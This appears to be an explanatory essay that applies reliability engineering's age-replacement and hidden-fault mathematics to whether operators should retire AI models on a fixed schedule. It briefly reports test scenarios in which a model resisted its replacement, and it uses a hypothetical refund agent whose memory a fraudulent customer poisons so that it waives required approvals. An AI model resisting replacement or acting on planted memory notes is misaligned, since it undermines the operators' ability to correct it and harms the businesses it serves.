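# Age-based preventive replacement as a model for AI term limits

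## Failure rates, ageing and what an AI term limit would replace

Under age-based preventive replacement, a maintenance policy from reliability engineering, a maintainer replaces a part when it fails or reaches a fixed age, whichever comes first. For example, a garage might change every timing belt at a set mileage, even if the belt looks sound. Because the policy means discarding working parts, it makes sense only if old parts are sufficiently more likely to fail than new ones.

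The same question comes up for AI systems. Suppose a company has used a language model for six months to answer customers and process refunds, and has found nothing wrong with it. Should the company retire the model anyway? If its policy is to do so, it has adopted a term limit, which is a fixed date or amount of use after which an operator replaces or resets all or part of an AI system, whether or not anyone has found a fault. The phrase comes from politics. Ballotpedia's *Term limits on the ballot* defines a term limit as a restriction on the number of terms a person may serve in an elected office. Part of the appeal of political term limits is the idea that long tenure corrupts. It is much less clear that anything similar happens to software, and six months of good behaviour could equally be a reason to keep the model.

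### Failure rate, survival and the bathtub curve

If 1,000 identical pumps start work on the same day and 100 fail in the first month, 90 in the second and 81 in the third, 729 are still working after three months. The survival function S(t) is the probability that a unit has not failed by age t, so here S(3) = 0.729. The probability that a pump has failed by the end of month three is F(3) = 1 − S(3) = 0.271.

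The monthly count of failures is dropping, which might suggest that pumps get better with age. They don't. The failures come out of a shrinking group: 100 of 1,000, then 90 of 900, then 81 of 810. The chance is 10% every time. This is the failure rate, or hazard rate, h(t): the chance per unit of time that a unit fails now, given that it has not failed yet. In continuous time the two quantities determine each other:

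h(t) = −S′(t) / S(t), and S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du).

A constant h of about 0.1054 per month reproduces the pumps, since exp(−0.1054 × 3) is 0.729.

The condition "given that it has not failed yet" applies to the company's model, which has reached month six without a known failure. The useful comparison is between the old unit's chance of failing in month seven and a new unit's chance of failing in month one. For the pumps, both chances are 10%, so replacing one gains nothing. If 162 of the 810 pumps had failed in month three, the rate would have doubled to 20%, and a new pump would have been less likely than an old one to fail in the following month, provided the old pumps' rate did not fall back.

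When engineers plot h(t) against age, they often get a curve shaped like a bathtub, high at both ends. The rate falls at first because units with manufacturing defects fail early and drop out. It then stays flat for a long time, when failures come from accidents that strike old and new units alike, and finally climbs as the units wear out. Scheduled replacement does harm in the early phase, because it replaces a proven unit with one that may have a defect, and it is a waste in the flat phase. It can help only in the wear-out phase, and the replacement formula of reliability theory gives the exact condition under which it does. All of this assumes that a failure is evident when it happens. The rule changes for undetected faults, which give no sign and last until someone tests or replaces the unit.

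Many electronic products follow the bathtub curve, but others do not, and spacecraft have shown failure rates that keep falling with age. To place a product on the curve, an engineer needs a large number of units in use and good records of their failures. This is hard for AI operators, because each model release is a new design with a short service history. Age can also be measured in units other than time. Railways count the distance between failures, and makers of mechanical parts count cycles of movement. For AI, the choice of measure depends on which part of the system is supposed to be ageing.

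### Four parts that an operator could replace

"Retire the AI" is ambiguous. *How to Count AIs*, a law article on liability for AI agents, points out that a "single" agent is often an ensemble of instances running on several models. For a term limit, it helps to separate four parts.

The weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how a model responds. An instance is one running copy of the model together with its context, the text it has in view while it works (instructions, conversation, tool results and its own earlier output). Persistent memory is the notes, summaries or files the system keeps between sessions. The operator also grants the system access and tools, such as passwords, payment permissions and connections to other software.

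| Part | Clock by which it would age | What replacement resets | What replacement leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Calendar time | Learned dispositions, including any flaws | Saved notes, permissions |
| Instance and its context | Turns or tokens | Conversation, tool results, earlier output | Weights, saved notes |
| Persistent memory | Sessions | Notes and files, good and bad alike | Weights, permissions |
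| Access and tools | Number of adversarial attempts | Credentials, permissions, tool installations | Weights, saved notes |

The first row is unusual because the weights of most deployed systems do not change in use. Microsoft, which sells access to many developers' models through its Foundry service, keeps the weights of every generally available model fixed, and its security patches to the surrounding software do not affect the model's outputs. If such a model "ages", the cause must lie outside it, either because the world has changed since its training data was collected or because attackers have learned what works against that particular model.

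An agent's effective state keeps changing while its weights stay frozen. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent compresses its interaction history, retrieves from a growing memory store, revises facts after updates and goes through routine maintenance. Most of these processes depend on use. An agent that sits idle for six months accumulates little history to compress, while a busy one may change as much in a day, so a limit in months would treat agents the same even if they had changed by very different amounts.

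How widely a fault shows also depends on where it is. According to *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, a bad item in memory may surface only when a matching task retrieves it, whereas a bad adapter (a small set of extra weights added to a model) can surface whenever a compatible prompt triggers the changed behaviour. The survey adds that operators easily mistake such a fault for an ordinary limitation of the model unless they have logged which components were active. Operators need to know which component failed to decide which one to replace on a schedule.

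Operators can already give one part of an AI system a short term and another part none. In *Mary, Mary, quite contrary, how long do your agents live?*, the investor Tunguz describes a personal assistant whose session lasts 24 hours. At midnight the agent saves what it has learned to a preferences file and terminates, and the next morning a new session loads the file. The reset clears the context completely, but any error the agent saved to the file carries over into the new session. This makes it a partial renewal, meaning a reset that restores only some of the system to as-new condition.

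Replacing an AI system does not change what it has already done. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers this objection for an agent instance that writes product code. Suspending the instance stops it from writing more code, but latent faults remain in products that have already shipped. The paper's remedy is to audit every shipped version that contains the instance's work and recall any that fail.

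### Three events that a failure rate could count

A pump fails in a single event, when it stops pumping. Misalignment is harder to count. Here it means a disposition to pursue aims or take actions that the people responsible for the system did not intend and would not approve. A refund agent that has acquired a tendency to waive the approval its operators require is misaligned, whatever the source of the tendency, but adding up an invoice wrongly is only an error of competence.

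Suppose that in session 10 a fraudulent customer misaligns this agent by getting it to save a note that large claims need no approval. The agent first acts on the note in session 40, when a large claim arrives and the agent pays it. The operator finds out in session 55, when an auditor notices. Becoming misaligned, acting on the misalignment and being detected each have their own rate, and the three rates don't necessarily change together.

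The differences matter for a term limit. If the operator had wiped the memory at session 30, the payment would never have gone out, even though nobody knew anything was wrong. A wipe at session 50 would have come too late to stop the payment and might have destroyed the evidence. If the disposition had already been in the weights at release, there would have been no onset after deployment to count. The action and its discovery would still have come at a later age, so from the outside the system could look as if it had gone bad with time.

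Operators mostly record when they discover a fault, which makes incident records an unreliable source for failure rates. A company that doubles its audits will record a higher rate even if the system has not changed, and one that audits less will record a lower rate. The claim that AI systems age is about when faults begin, or when the system acts on them, but the time of discovery also depends on the auditor.

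Researchers can separate a fault's onset from its detection when they control the onset. *Many Steps into One* (2026) did this for a simpler fault than misalignment: shortcuts stored in an agent's memory that go stale when somebody edits the material they rely on. The study measured the delay from the first query after the edit until a monitoring rule retired the shortcut, counted in uses of the shortcut. Some shortcuts were still in service when a stream of 200,000 queries ran out, so the analysis estimated the survival function with the Kaplan–Meier method, a standard technique that accounts for such unfinished cases. Here the survival function gives the probability that a fault is still undetected after a given number of uses, so higher values are worse. The method requires a known moment of onset, which misaligned dispositions usually lack.

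### How developers retire models now

Developers already retire models on scheduled dates, for reasons that have little to do with wear. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) describes retirement as necessary for making new models available, because the cost and complexity of serving models publicly grow roughly in proportion to their number. An OpenAI email to customers, *Deprecation notice*, says a round of shutdowns in 2026 is meant to improve reliability and simplify the choice of model.

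Most published retirement dates are the earliest on which a model may be withdrawn. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice and lists Claude Opus 5.5 for retirement "not sooner than" 22 September 2027. In practice, terms vary considerably. Claude Opus 4.1 left service exactly one year after the date in its name, and Claude Haiku 3 lasted a little over 25 months. Google's *Gemini deprecations* also gives the earliest possible shutdown dates, several of them a year to the day after release. AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets an end of life "no sooner than" a given date, with either six months' or 45 days' notice. OpenAI commits to notice periods of at least six months for generally available models, three months for specialised variants, and perhaps two weeks for previews. These minimums protect customers from losing a model too early, whereas a term limit would set a maximum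 time in service.

Microsoft comes closest to setting a ceiling on a model's age. On the day a model becomes generally available, Microsoft sets a retirement date 18 months away. It closes the model to new customers after 12 months and grants no extensions. Some older models have run longer, such as the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which retired in March 2026. The date doesn't depend on the model's condition, but Microsoft's stated reason for retiring models is that newer, more capable ones supersede them. It names the official replacement only 90 to 120 days before retirement, because an earlier choice might be out of date by the time customers move. Customers therefore accept a retirement date more than a year before anyone knows what the replacement will be, whereas a garage replacing a belt knows that the new one will be the same as the old one was when new.

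These policies handle safety problems separately. Microsoft reserves the right to retire a model on shorter notice if it finds a security or compliance problem, and OpenAI makes a similar exception to its notice periods. *Deployment Corrections* (2023) sets out contingency plans for withdrawing a deployed model that turns out to be dangerous because the developer's checks before release fell short. All of these measures respond to a fault that somebody has found, so our company with its faultless model would have no reason to use them.

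Some evidence also suggests that retirement can provoke the behaviour a term limit is meant to prevent. Anthropic reports that in fictional test scenarios Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement. It strongly preferred ethical means, but engaged in misaligned behaviour when the scenario left it no other option. Because these scenarios were constructed to restrict its options, they can't be used to estimate how often this would happen in real deployments. They suggest, however, that a model's failure rate could change as its replacement date approaches if it has access to that date.

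An AI model can be retired without being deleted. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of all publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It formally retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, and to developers by request, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. A term limit meant to remove a flaw from use would therefore have to specify who may still run the old model.

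### Proposals that resemble a term limit

No established proposal seems to go by the name "AI term limits". The nearest older idea is an expiration date for models, which VentureBeat's *Could expiration dates for AI systems help prevent bias* discussed when GPT-3 was a current system. The concern was that stale training data leads to errors and biases. On its expiration date, a model would stop making predictions, alert its developer or start its own retraining. Andre Fu, a student researcher at the University of Toronto, asked who would choose the date and on what grounds, and how to stop users from removing the mechanism from a leaked model. Bhuwan Dhingra of Duke University preferred a model whose own confidence estimates indicated when it was out of date, which amounts to replacement based on condition instead of age.

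*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) proposes the term "agent senescence" for four kinds of progressive degradation and claims that most agents in production suffer from all four at once. It describes its biological analogies as heuristic. It also leaves open how the expected time to a violation depends on the rate of drift and the safety margin, and an operator would need that relationship, or something similar, to calculate a replacement date.

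In other cases, a claim about the system expires. The code-writing agent's safety claim is valid for three months and only for a stated model version, set of permissions and scaffold (the software that runs the model as an agent). If any of these changes, the agent loses the right to merge its code until it passes the evaluation again. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask how long such an argument remains valid and why. The case under review was an argument that a model lacked the ability to scheme, and the reviewers were concerned that the developer was actively working to add capabilities that could undermine that argument. The argument can therefore go out of date even if the weights of any given model do not change.

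*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) applies a similar idea to the rules that developers write for coding agents after failures. It recommends labelling each rule with the model version that prompted it and a re-test date. In a small replay, three of four past failures did not recur on the current model, even without the rules written to prevent them. The replay's 30 sessions took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. When a test is that cheap and can reveal the fault, an operator may do better to schedule the test and replace only what fails it.

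## When replacing on schedule lowers the number of failures

A garage deciding when to change a belt and a company deciding when to retire a working AI model both weigh a small, certain cost against a large, possible one. Reliability theory expresses this tradeoff as a formula whose inputs are the cost of a planned replacement, the cost of a failure, and the survival function S(t). The same formula applies to belts and software if a few assumptions hold.

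In an age-replacement policy, T is the age at which the maintainer replaces a unit that is still working. A planned replacement costs c. A failure costs a larger amount, C, which covers the emergency replacement and any damage. Every replacement is a full renewal, so each new unit starts with the same survival function S(t), and its lifetime doesn't depend on those of earlier units. The maintainer notices each failure immediately.

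### The long-run cost of a schedule

Call the time from one installation to the next a cycle. A cycle ends in a planned replacement with probability S(T) and in a failure with probability F(T), so its average cost is c·S(T) + C·F(T). To get its average length, note that the unit is still in service at any age t before T with probability S(t). Adding these probabilities up gives

L(T) = ∫₀ᵀ S(t) dt.

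Over many cycles, total cost divided by total time settles down to the average cost of a cycle divided by its average length. (This is the renewal reward theorem.) The long-run cost per unit of time is therefore

g(T) = [c·S(T) + C·F(T)] / L(T).

A replacement schedule prevents no failures among the pumps that fail at a constant 10% a month, so it only adds cost. With a three-month schedule, 72.9% of cycles end in a planned replacement and 27.1% in a failure. If a planned replacement costs c and a failure costs 10c, the average cycle costs 3.44c. It lasts 2.57 months, so the schedule costs about 1.34c a month. Without a schedule, the owner pays only for failures, which cost about 1.05c a month. The schedule therefore raises the monthly cost by 27%.

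To find the cheapest T, set the derivative of g to zero. Since S(T) = 1 − F(T), the numerator of g equals c + (C − c)·F(T), and its derivative is (C − c)·h(T)·S(T). The derivative of L(T) is S(T). By the quotient rule, g is stationary when

(C − c)·h(T)·S(T)·L(T) = S(T)·[c + (C − c)·F(T)].

Dividing both sides by (C − c)·S(T) and rearranging gives the optimum condition:

h(T)·L(T) − F(T) = c / (C − c).

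The same equation can be written as (C − c)·h(T) = g(T). The left side is the extra cost the owner risks by running the unit for one more day, and the right side is the average daily cost of the policy. Keeping the unit saves money as long as the left side is smaller than the right.

The failure rate determines whether the condition has a solution. Because F(T) is the integral of h(t)·S(t) from 0 to T, the left side of the optimum condition equals

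D(T) = ∫₀ᵀ [h(T) − h(t)]·S(t) dt,

which compares the failure rate at age T with the rate at every earlier age. If the rate is constant, the bracket is zero throughout, so D(T) is zero at every T. If the rate falls with age, D(T) is negative. The right side, c/(C − c), is positive, so neither case has a solution. The cost keeps dropping as T grows, and the cheapest policy is to wait for the unit to fail.

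Some units have a failure rate that falls at some ages and rises at others. The derivative of D(T) is h′(T)·L(T), so D falls wherever the failure rate falls. At a minimum of the cost, D must cross c/(C − c) from below, so the age that minimizes cost cannot lie where the failure rate is falling. *Nonoptimality of Planned Replacement in Intervals of Decreasing Failure Rate* (Denardo and Fox, 1966) proves this for both average and discounted cost.

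Scheduled replacement may not lower costs even when the failure rate rises at every age, because the rate can level off too low. Coolen-Schrijner and Coolen state in *On optimality criteria for age replacement* that the rate must eventually exceed C/[(C − c)·μ], where C is the cost of a failure, c is the cost of a planned replacement, and μ is the mean life of a new unit. The rate must rise at least 11% above 1/μ if a failure costs ten times as much as a planned replacement, and to more than double 1/μ if it costs only twice as much.

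This line of work goes back to Barlow and Hunter's *Optimum Preventive Maintenance Policies* (1960). They looked for the policy that keeps a system working the largest share of the time, and showed that the same mathematics also gives the minimum-cost solution. In *Adaptive Age Replacement* (1966), Fox cites Barlow and Proschan's 1965 book, *Mathematical Theory of Reliability*, for the standard case, in which the maintainer knows the failure distribution and wants the lowest cost per unit of time.

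### Counting failures alone

An operator worried about harm may care more about the number of failures than about cost. Each cycle ends in failure with probability F(T), so the long-run frequency of failures is F(T)/L(T). Without scheduled replacement, the frequency is 1/μ, or one failure per mean lifetime.

Let r(T) be the mean remaining life of a unit that has survived to age T:

r(T) = ∫ S(t) dt / S(T), with the integral running from T to infinity.

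The mean life of a new unit splits into the part before T and the part after it, μ = L(T) + S(T)·r(T). A schedule lowers the frequency of failures exactly when F(T)/L(T) < 1/μ. Substituting for F(T) and L(T) turns this into

μ·[1 − S(T)] < μ − S(T)·r(T),

and after cancelling μ and dividing by S(T), what remains is r(T) < μ. (The argument needs μ to be finite and some units to survive to T.) So a schedule reduces failures if and only if a unit that has reached the replacement age has, on average, less life left than a new one.

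The same substitution works with costs included. A schedule at age T is cheaper than waiting for failures exactly when

c/C < 1 − r(T)/μ.

If surviving units have 60% of a new unit's mean life left, for instance, replacing them on schedule lowers the long-run average cost only if a planned replacement costs less than 40% of what a failure costs. When planned replacements are free, replacing on schedule lowers the average cost whenever it lowers the number of failures.

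*An Adaptive Age Replacement Policy* (Fox, 1965) gives the usual rule of thumb that age replacement makes sense when a failure costs more than a planned replacement and the failure rate is strictly increasing. A strictly increasing rate guarantees that replacing on schedule lowers the number of failures, because an old unit always faces a higher rate than a new one would after the same additional time in service, so it fails sooner on average. But a schedule can also reduce failures when the rate is not strictly increasing.

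For the same type of unit, scheduled replacement can raise or lower the number of failures, depending on the replacement age. For example, a unit might have a bathtub-shaped failure rate of 0.02 a day for its first 10 days, 0.005 a day until day 60, and 0.05 a day after that. A new unit lasts 58 days on average, but one that has reached day 10 has about 60 days left, so replacing at day 10 makes failures 16% more frequent. At day 60 the mean remaining life is only 20 days, so replacing then cuts failures by 54%.

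A schedule can also fail to help even when the failure rate jumps just after the replacement age. Suppose the rate is 0.01 a day until day 50, triples to 0.03 for ten days, and then drops to 0.002 for good. Replacing every unit on day 50 avoids the ten days of higher risk, but it makes failures 2.7 times as frequent, because units that survive those days last a very long time. The mean remaining life on day 50 is 379 days, against 269 for a new unit. The company with the six-month-old model therefore needs to compare the whole of its remaining life with a new model's, not just its chance of failing next month.

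However, the operator can't choose a replacement interval by counting failures alone. If the failure rate starts at zero and rises, more frequent replacement always means fewer failures, so minimizing failures would mean replacing continuously. The cost c of each planned replacement, including any disruption, rules this out.

### A worked example

The Weibull model lets one number, the shape parameter k, control whether the failure rate rises or falls. Its survival function and failure rate are

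S(t) = exp[−(t/β)ᵏ] and h(t) = (k/β)·(t/β)ᵏ⁻¹.

The scale β is the age by which about 63% of units have failed. Suppose β is 100 days and a failure costs ten times as much as a planned replacement. Then C = 10c, and the right side of the optimum condition is 1/9.

With k = 2, the failure rate rises in proportion to age. The best replacement age has no simple formula, but solving the condition numerically gives 33.65 days, which agrees with the value Coolen-Schrijner and Coolen tabulate. The table rounds this to 34 days and uses the same schedule for units with a constant failure rate (k = 1) and a falling one (k = 0.5).

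| | k = 2 (rising rate) | k = 1 (constant rate) | k = 0.5 (falling rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean life of a new unit | 89 days | 100 days | 200 days |
| Mean remaining life at day 34 | 63 days | 100 days | 317 days |
| Failures per 1,000 days, no schedule | 11.3 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| Failures per 1,000 days, 34-day schedule | 3.3 | 10.0 | 19.0 |
| Cost per 1,000 days, no schedule | 113c | 100c | 50c |
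| Cost per 1,000 days, 34-day schedule | 61c | 125c | 214c |

For k = 2 the schedule cuts failures by about 70%, and the daily cost drops from about 0.113c to 0.061c. But the owner has to make many more replacements. Over 1,000 days there are about 27 planned replacements and 3.3 failures, compared with 11.3 failures and no planned replacements without the schedule. For k = 1 the number of failures doesn't change, so the planned replacements are wasted. For k = 0.5 the schedule makes failures almost four times as frequent, because it keeps replacing units that have survived the dangerous early period with new ones that haven't.

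As ageing gets sharper, the best replacement age first falls and then rises. With the same costs and scale, it is 69 days for k = 1.2, 34 days for k = 2, and 64 days for k = 10. When ageing is mild, each replacement does little to prevent failures, so it is better to replace units less often. When ageing is very sharp, almost all failures happen close to day 100, so the owner can safely wait until nearer that day.

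The formula also assumes that the owner will follow the same policy indefinitely. Coolen-Schrijner and Coolen compare this with minimising the expected cost per day over the life of a single unit, which seems more natural for someone who expects to revise the policy after each replacement. An early failure weighs heavily in that calculation because the whole cost C is divided by only a few days of service, so the best age for k = 2 drops from 34 days to 24. Planning for two cycles brings it back to 30 days, so the long-run formula is a reasonable approximation unless the next replacement is the last under the current policy.

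### When nobody knows the survival function

The analysis so far assumes that S(t) is known, but an operator of a new system might have only a rough idea of its mean life. Fox cites the result that, when the operator knows only the mean, replacing only at failure gives the lowest worst-case long-run cost.

Without a schedule, the cost is C/μ whatever the shape of the lifetime distribution. With a schedule, the maintainer has to allow for the possibility of a constant failure rate with the same mean, in which case the cost is c/L(T) + (C − c)/μ. This is always more than C/μ because L(T) is shorter than μ, so any schedule exposes the maintainer to a higher possible cost than having none.

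This worst-case reasoning is very cautious, and someone with good reason to expect wear-out need not follow it, but it puts the burden of evidence on the person proposing the schedule. Fox suggests making no planned replacements for the first few units when initial information is too vague to quantify. He also points out that a failure gives more information than a planned replacement, which shows only that the unit would have lasted longer than the interval. A strict schedule can therefore prevent the maintainer from collecting the data needed to check it. But running units until they fail is a bad way to learn when a failure could do serious harm.

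The number of failures needed may be small. Coolen-Schrijner and Coolen developed a method that assumes nothing about the shape of the failure rate and tested it on simulated lifetimes of units that wear out. With ten observed failures, the recommended replacement age was usually close to the true optimum. Occasionally, though, a sample of ten showed no wear-out by chance, and the recommended age was then far off.

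### The airline evidence

Airlines once overhauled most equipment on a schedule because they believed every part wore out at a certain age. In 1961 a joint task force of the US Federal Aviation Administration and the airlines reported that reliability and the control of overhaul times were "not necessarily directly associated topics", according to Reliabilityweb's *U.S. Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data*. The best-known evidence came from *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, a 1978 report for the US Department of Defense by F. Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap of United Airlines. United had plotted failure rate against age for many aircraft components, and the curves fell into six patterns.

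| Pattern | Failure rate as the item ages | Share of items |
|---|---|---|
| A | High at first, then low and steady, then climbing sharply (the bathtub curve) | 4% |
| B | Steady or slowly rising, then climbing sharply | 2% |
| C | Rising gradually, with no clear wear-out age | 5% |
| D | Low when new, then rising quickly to a constant level | 89% for D, E and F together |
| E | Constant at all ages | |
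| F | High at first, then constant or rising very slowly | |

Only 6% of the items had a pronounced wear-out age. Nowlan and Heap thought an age limit might help a very few of the 5% in pattern C but could not improve the remaining 89%. The items that wore out were mostly simple, such as tires, brake pads and structural parts.

They attributed the difference to the number of ways an item can fail. A tire has few, and its failures cluster around a typical age. A complex item such as an engine can fail in many ways, each with its own typical age, so its failures are spread over its whole life. Unless one kind of failure dominates, no single replacement age would prevent many of them. Overhaul could even do harm by returning equipment with a stable failure rate to the early period of high failures. WBDG, an online guide to building design, quotes their conclusion that a policy based only on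 a maximum operating age would have little or no effect on the failure rate.

An operator could easily set a bad limit by using the average age of failed units, which is a very poor guide to how long units last if most have not failed yet. In one of Nowlan and Heap's examples, 21 of 50 newly installed jet engines failed within 2,000 operating hours, at an average age of 861 hours. The other 29 were still running. When Nowlan and Heap divided the hours flown by all 50 engines by the number of failures, they got one failure per 3,622 hours.

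Another of their examples applies the formula for failures alone to separate data from the same type of engine. With no age limit, the engines had a mean life of 1,811 hours and failed 552 times per million hours. If the airline overhauled them at 2,000 hours, 42% would survive to the limit, the average time between shop visits would fall to 1,393 hours, and there would be 416 failures per million hours. The schedule would prevent about 136 failures per million hours, a quarter of the total, even though the failure rate of these engines rose only gradually. It would also require 302 planned overhauls per million hours, so Nowlan and Heap calculated that it would pay only if a planned overhaul cost less than 45% of a repair after failure. The condition on mean remaining life gives the same figure, because an engine at 2,000 hours has about 995 hours left, and 1 − 995/1,811 is 0.45.

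Nowlan and Heap accepted age limits for some parts, such as turbine disks, which develop metal fatigue that inspections can't reliably catch and whose failure can be catastrophic. The manufacturer tests the part, estimates its average life and sets the limit at a conservative fraction of it. The limit applies only to the disk, and the rest of the engine stays in service. Where an inspection can detect trouble in time, Nowlan and Heap preferred it to any age limit because it leaves sound parts in use.

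### How far the airline shares generalise

The 89% figure has long been used outside aviation, but it may not hold there, because the share of equipment that follows each failure pattern depends on the environment and on what the owner does before deployment. Reliabilityweb compares the United Airlines results with a 1973 study by Broberg and a 1982 study by the US Navy. In all three, only 3% or 4% of equipment followed the bathtub curve. But 20% of the Navy's items had an identifiable wear-out age, a difference the article attributes partly to corrosion at sea. Most of the Navy's items also lacked the early period of high failures, probably because the Navy tests and runs in its equipment before putting it into service.

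They also depend on the threshold for counting a component as ageing. Tim Allen, who analysed submarine maintenance records for the US Navy, counted a component as gradually ageing (pattern C) only if its yearly failure rate rose by more than 0.3 percentage points a year and age explained at least 10% of the variation. At that slope, Reliabilityweb notes, a failure rate of 10% a year would take 33 years to reach 20%. This threshold seems sensible for deciding on overhauls, but it means that "no relationship with age" includes some components that age slowly.

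Missing data are another problem. The Navy's database had no records available from before 1989, so Reliabilityweb reports that the first-year failures of many submarines are unknown. Nobody can observe wear-out, either, in equipment that owners always replace before it gets old. Allen therefore warned that results could change as components reached ages no one had yet studied.

Ron Moore and Doug Plucknette, two maintenance consultants writing for Reliabilityweb, question the common practice of calling patterns A to C "age-related" and D to F "random", because a high failure rate in new equipment is an effect of age too. The published curves also lack explicit time scales, although the early period might last a day for an electronic instrument and a year for a transformer. Poor workmanship can change the pattern, so a component's curve may reflect how it was installed as much as the component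 itself. For example, a misaligned bearing may appear to wear out gradually, while an unlubricated one fails early.

These objections do not show that most equipment needs replacing at a fixed age. Allen found no relationship between age and reliability for most of the submarine components he studied, and the Navy removed many scheduled overhauls as a result. One rule had required new hydraulic cylinders for the torpedo tubes every 160 months. The records showed no increase in failures with age, and existing pressure tests could detect a deteriorating cylinder in time to replace it. Dropping the rule for one class of submarine avoided about $2.3 million in costs.

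In one of Allen's cases, scheduled overhauls would have helped little even though the equipment aged. The failure rate of an air dehydrator rose over its life, and ordinary repairs were not bringing it back down. Before ordering an overhaul, the engineer compared overhauled dehydrators with new ones and found that an overhaul would bring little improvement. The mean-remaining-life condition compares an old unit with a new one, but an overhauled dehydrator was not as good as new. An operator who resets an AI system but reloads its saved notes likewise has to check whether the reset system is as good as a new one.

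## Why undetected faults change the rule

The classical replacement formula assumes that the owner notices every failure immediately. But a smoke alarm can stop working without any sign, and the household may find out only when someone presses the test button or a fire breaks out.

*Failure-Finding Frequency for a Repairable System subject to Hidden Failures* (Lienhardt, Hugues and colleagues) gives the example of an aircraft's standby radio, which can break without anyone knowing while the main radio works. The paper cites an estimate that up to 40% of the failure modes in a complex industrial system are hidden in this way.

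If faults can go undetected, the company whose model has shown no fault in six months doesn't know that the model works, so it has to ask how likely it is that the model has already gone wrong.

### The share of time spent faulty

Suppose that faults arise at a constant rate λ and give no sign, and that the owner replaces the unit every T days whatever its condition. Every new unit starts out sound. The probability that a unit is faulty at age t is then 1 − e^(−λt), and averaging this over the interval gives the share of time spent faulty:

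(1/T)·∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−λt)) dt = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT).

When λT is small, the expected fraction of the interval spent with an undetected fault is about λT/2. The chance of a fault during the interval is roughly λT, and a fault starts halfway through on average, so it lasts for half the interval on average.

With one fault per 1,000 days, a unit is faulty about 1.5% of the time if it is replaced monthly and 16% if it is replaced yearly. Without replacement, the share tends to 100%, because every unit eventually develops a fault and nobody corrects it. Scheduled replacement can therefore be worthwhile even when the failure rate does not rise with age.

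The schedule helps by ending each fault sooner. It also causes slightly more faults to begin, because only a sound unit can develop a fault and the schedule keeps supplying sound units.

Safety engineers call this share the average probability of failure on demand. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* works through the example of a component that develops two undetected faults per million hours and is tested once a year. On average, about 56 years pass before a test finds it faulty. An operator with a single unit will therefore learn very little about λ from experience, but a site with 25 such components could expect a failed test about every two years.

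Their formulas also show how long, on average, a fault has been present when someone finds it. For a single unit with a low, constant failure rate, this is half the time since the last test. A company that audits its refund agent every month and finds a fault should assume that about two weeks of the agent's work is suspect, and possibly all of it since the last audit.

### The best interval

Let c be the cost of a replacement and d the harm that a faulty unit does per day. The average cost per day is then about

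c/T + d·λT/2.

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The derivative, −c/T² + dλ/2, is zero at

T = √(2c/(λd)).

With c = 1, d = 10 and λ = 0.001 per day, the best interval is √200, or about 14 days.

| Replacement interval | Share of time faulty | Replacement cost per day | Harm per day | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.05% | 1.00 | 0.005 | 1.01 |
| 7 days | 0.35% | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
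| 14 days | 0.70% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 30 days | 1.5% | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 365 days | 16% | 0.003 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| Never | tends to 100% | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The owner doesn't need to know λ precisely. An owner who believes faults are four times as common as they are will replace the unit twice as often as necessary but pay only 25% more than the minimum.

The daily harm d is often an average over rare events. Berrade, Cavalcante and Scarf calculate it in *Maintenance scheduling of a protection system subject to imperfect inspection and replacement* by multiplying how often a protective device is needed by the cost of each failure to work. Their example is a safety device on a machine that makes drinks cartons. If the device isn't working when the machine's parts slip out of line, the machine may be damaged beyond repair. The same calculation works for the refund agent with the false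 note about large claims in its memory. If a large claim arrives every 20 days on average and paying it wrongly costs 200, then d is 10 per day. Frequent small losses could give the same d, and Berrade and colleagues leave open whether the same policy should apply to them as to rare large losses.

Nakagawa (1979), in *A summary of block replacement policies*, gives an exact condition that doesn't require a constant failure rate. In one of his policies, a failed unit stays failed until the next planned replacement. In the notation used here, the average cost per day is

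[c + d·∫₀ᵀ F(t) dt] / T,

and the best T satisfies

T·F(T) − ∫₀ᵀ F(t) dt = c/d.

The left side starts at zero, grows with T and approaches the mean life μ. A finite best interval therefore exists if μ > c/d, which is Nakagawa's condition. This means scheduled replacement is worthwhile if the cost of a replacement, c, is less than dμ, the harm a faulty unit would do over one mean lifetime. In the example, the cost is 1 and the harm would be 10,000.

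We can write this condition for the best T as d·F(T) = g(T), where g(T) is again the average daily cost of the policy. The failure rate h(T) doesn't appear in it. Under the classical rule, the owner compares g(T) with a multiple of h(T), which may rise or fall with age. Here the owner compares g(T) with a multiple of F(T), the probability that the unit has already failed, which never falls as an unchecked unit gets older.

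Even units with a falling failure rate can therefore be worth replacing. For the Weibull units with k = 0.5 and a scale of 100 days, a 34-day schedule made evident failures almost four times as frequent. But if nobody notices their failures, and c = 1 and d = 10, the best policy is to replace them about every 2.2 days. This costs about 1.4 per day, compared with 10 for never replacing them. The policy is still crude, because it discards many sound units that have survived their riskiest days, which an owner would keep if they could tell which units were sound.

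### The ten-year rule for smoke alarms

The standard advice is to replace smoke alarms after ten years, which is something like a term limit. Lee's *Smoke Alarm Paradox* reports that field studies in the late 1970s and early 1980s put their failure rate at about 3% a year, or four failures per million hours. According to the Minnesota Department of Public Safety's *Smoke Alarm Replacement*, at that rate 97% of alarms still work after one year, 73% after ten and 54% after twenty.

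Pemberton's *Alarm Age Fact Sheet*, which gives the US National Fire Protection Association's reasons, calls the choice of ten years a value judgment. It did not come from an optimum formula. Annual replacement would be very expensive, and 15 years seemed too risky because the alarm would more likely than not have failed by then. But at a constant failure rate of 3% a year, only about 37% of alarms would have failed by year 15.

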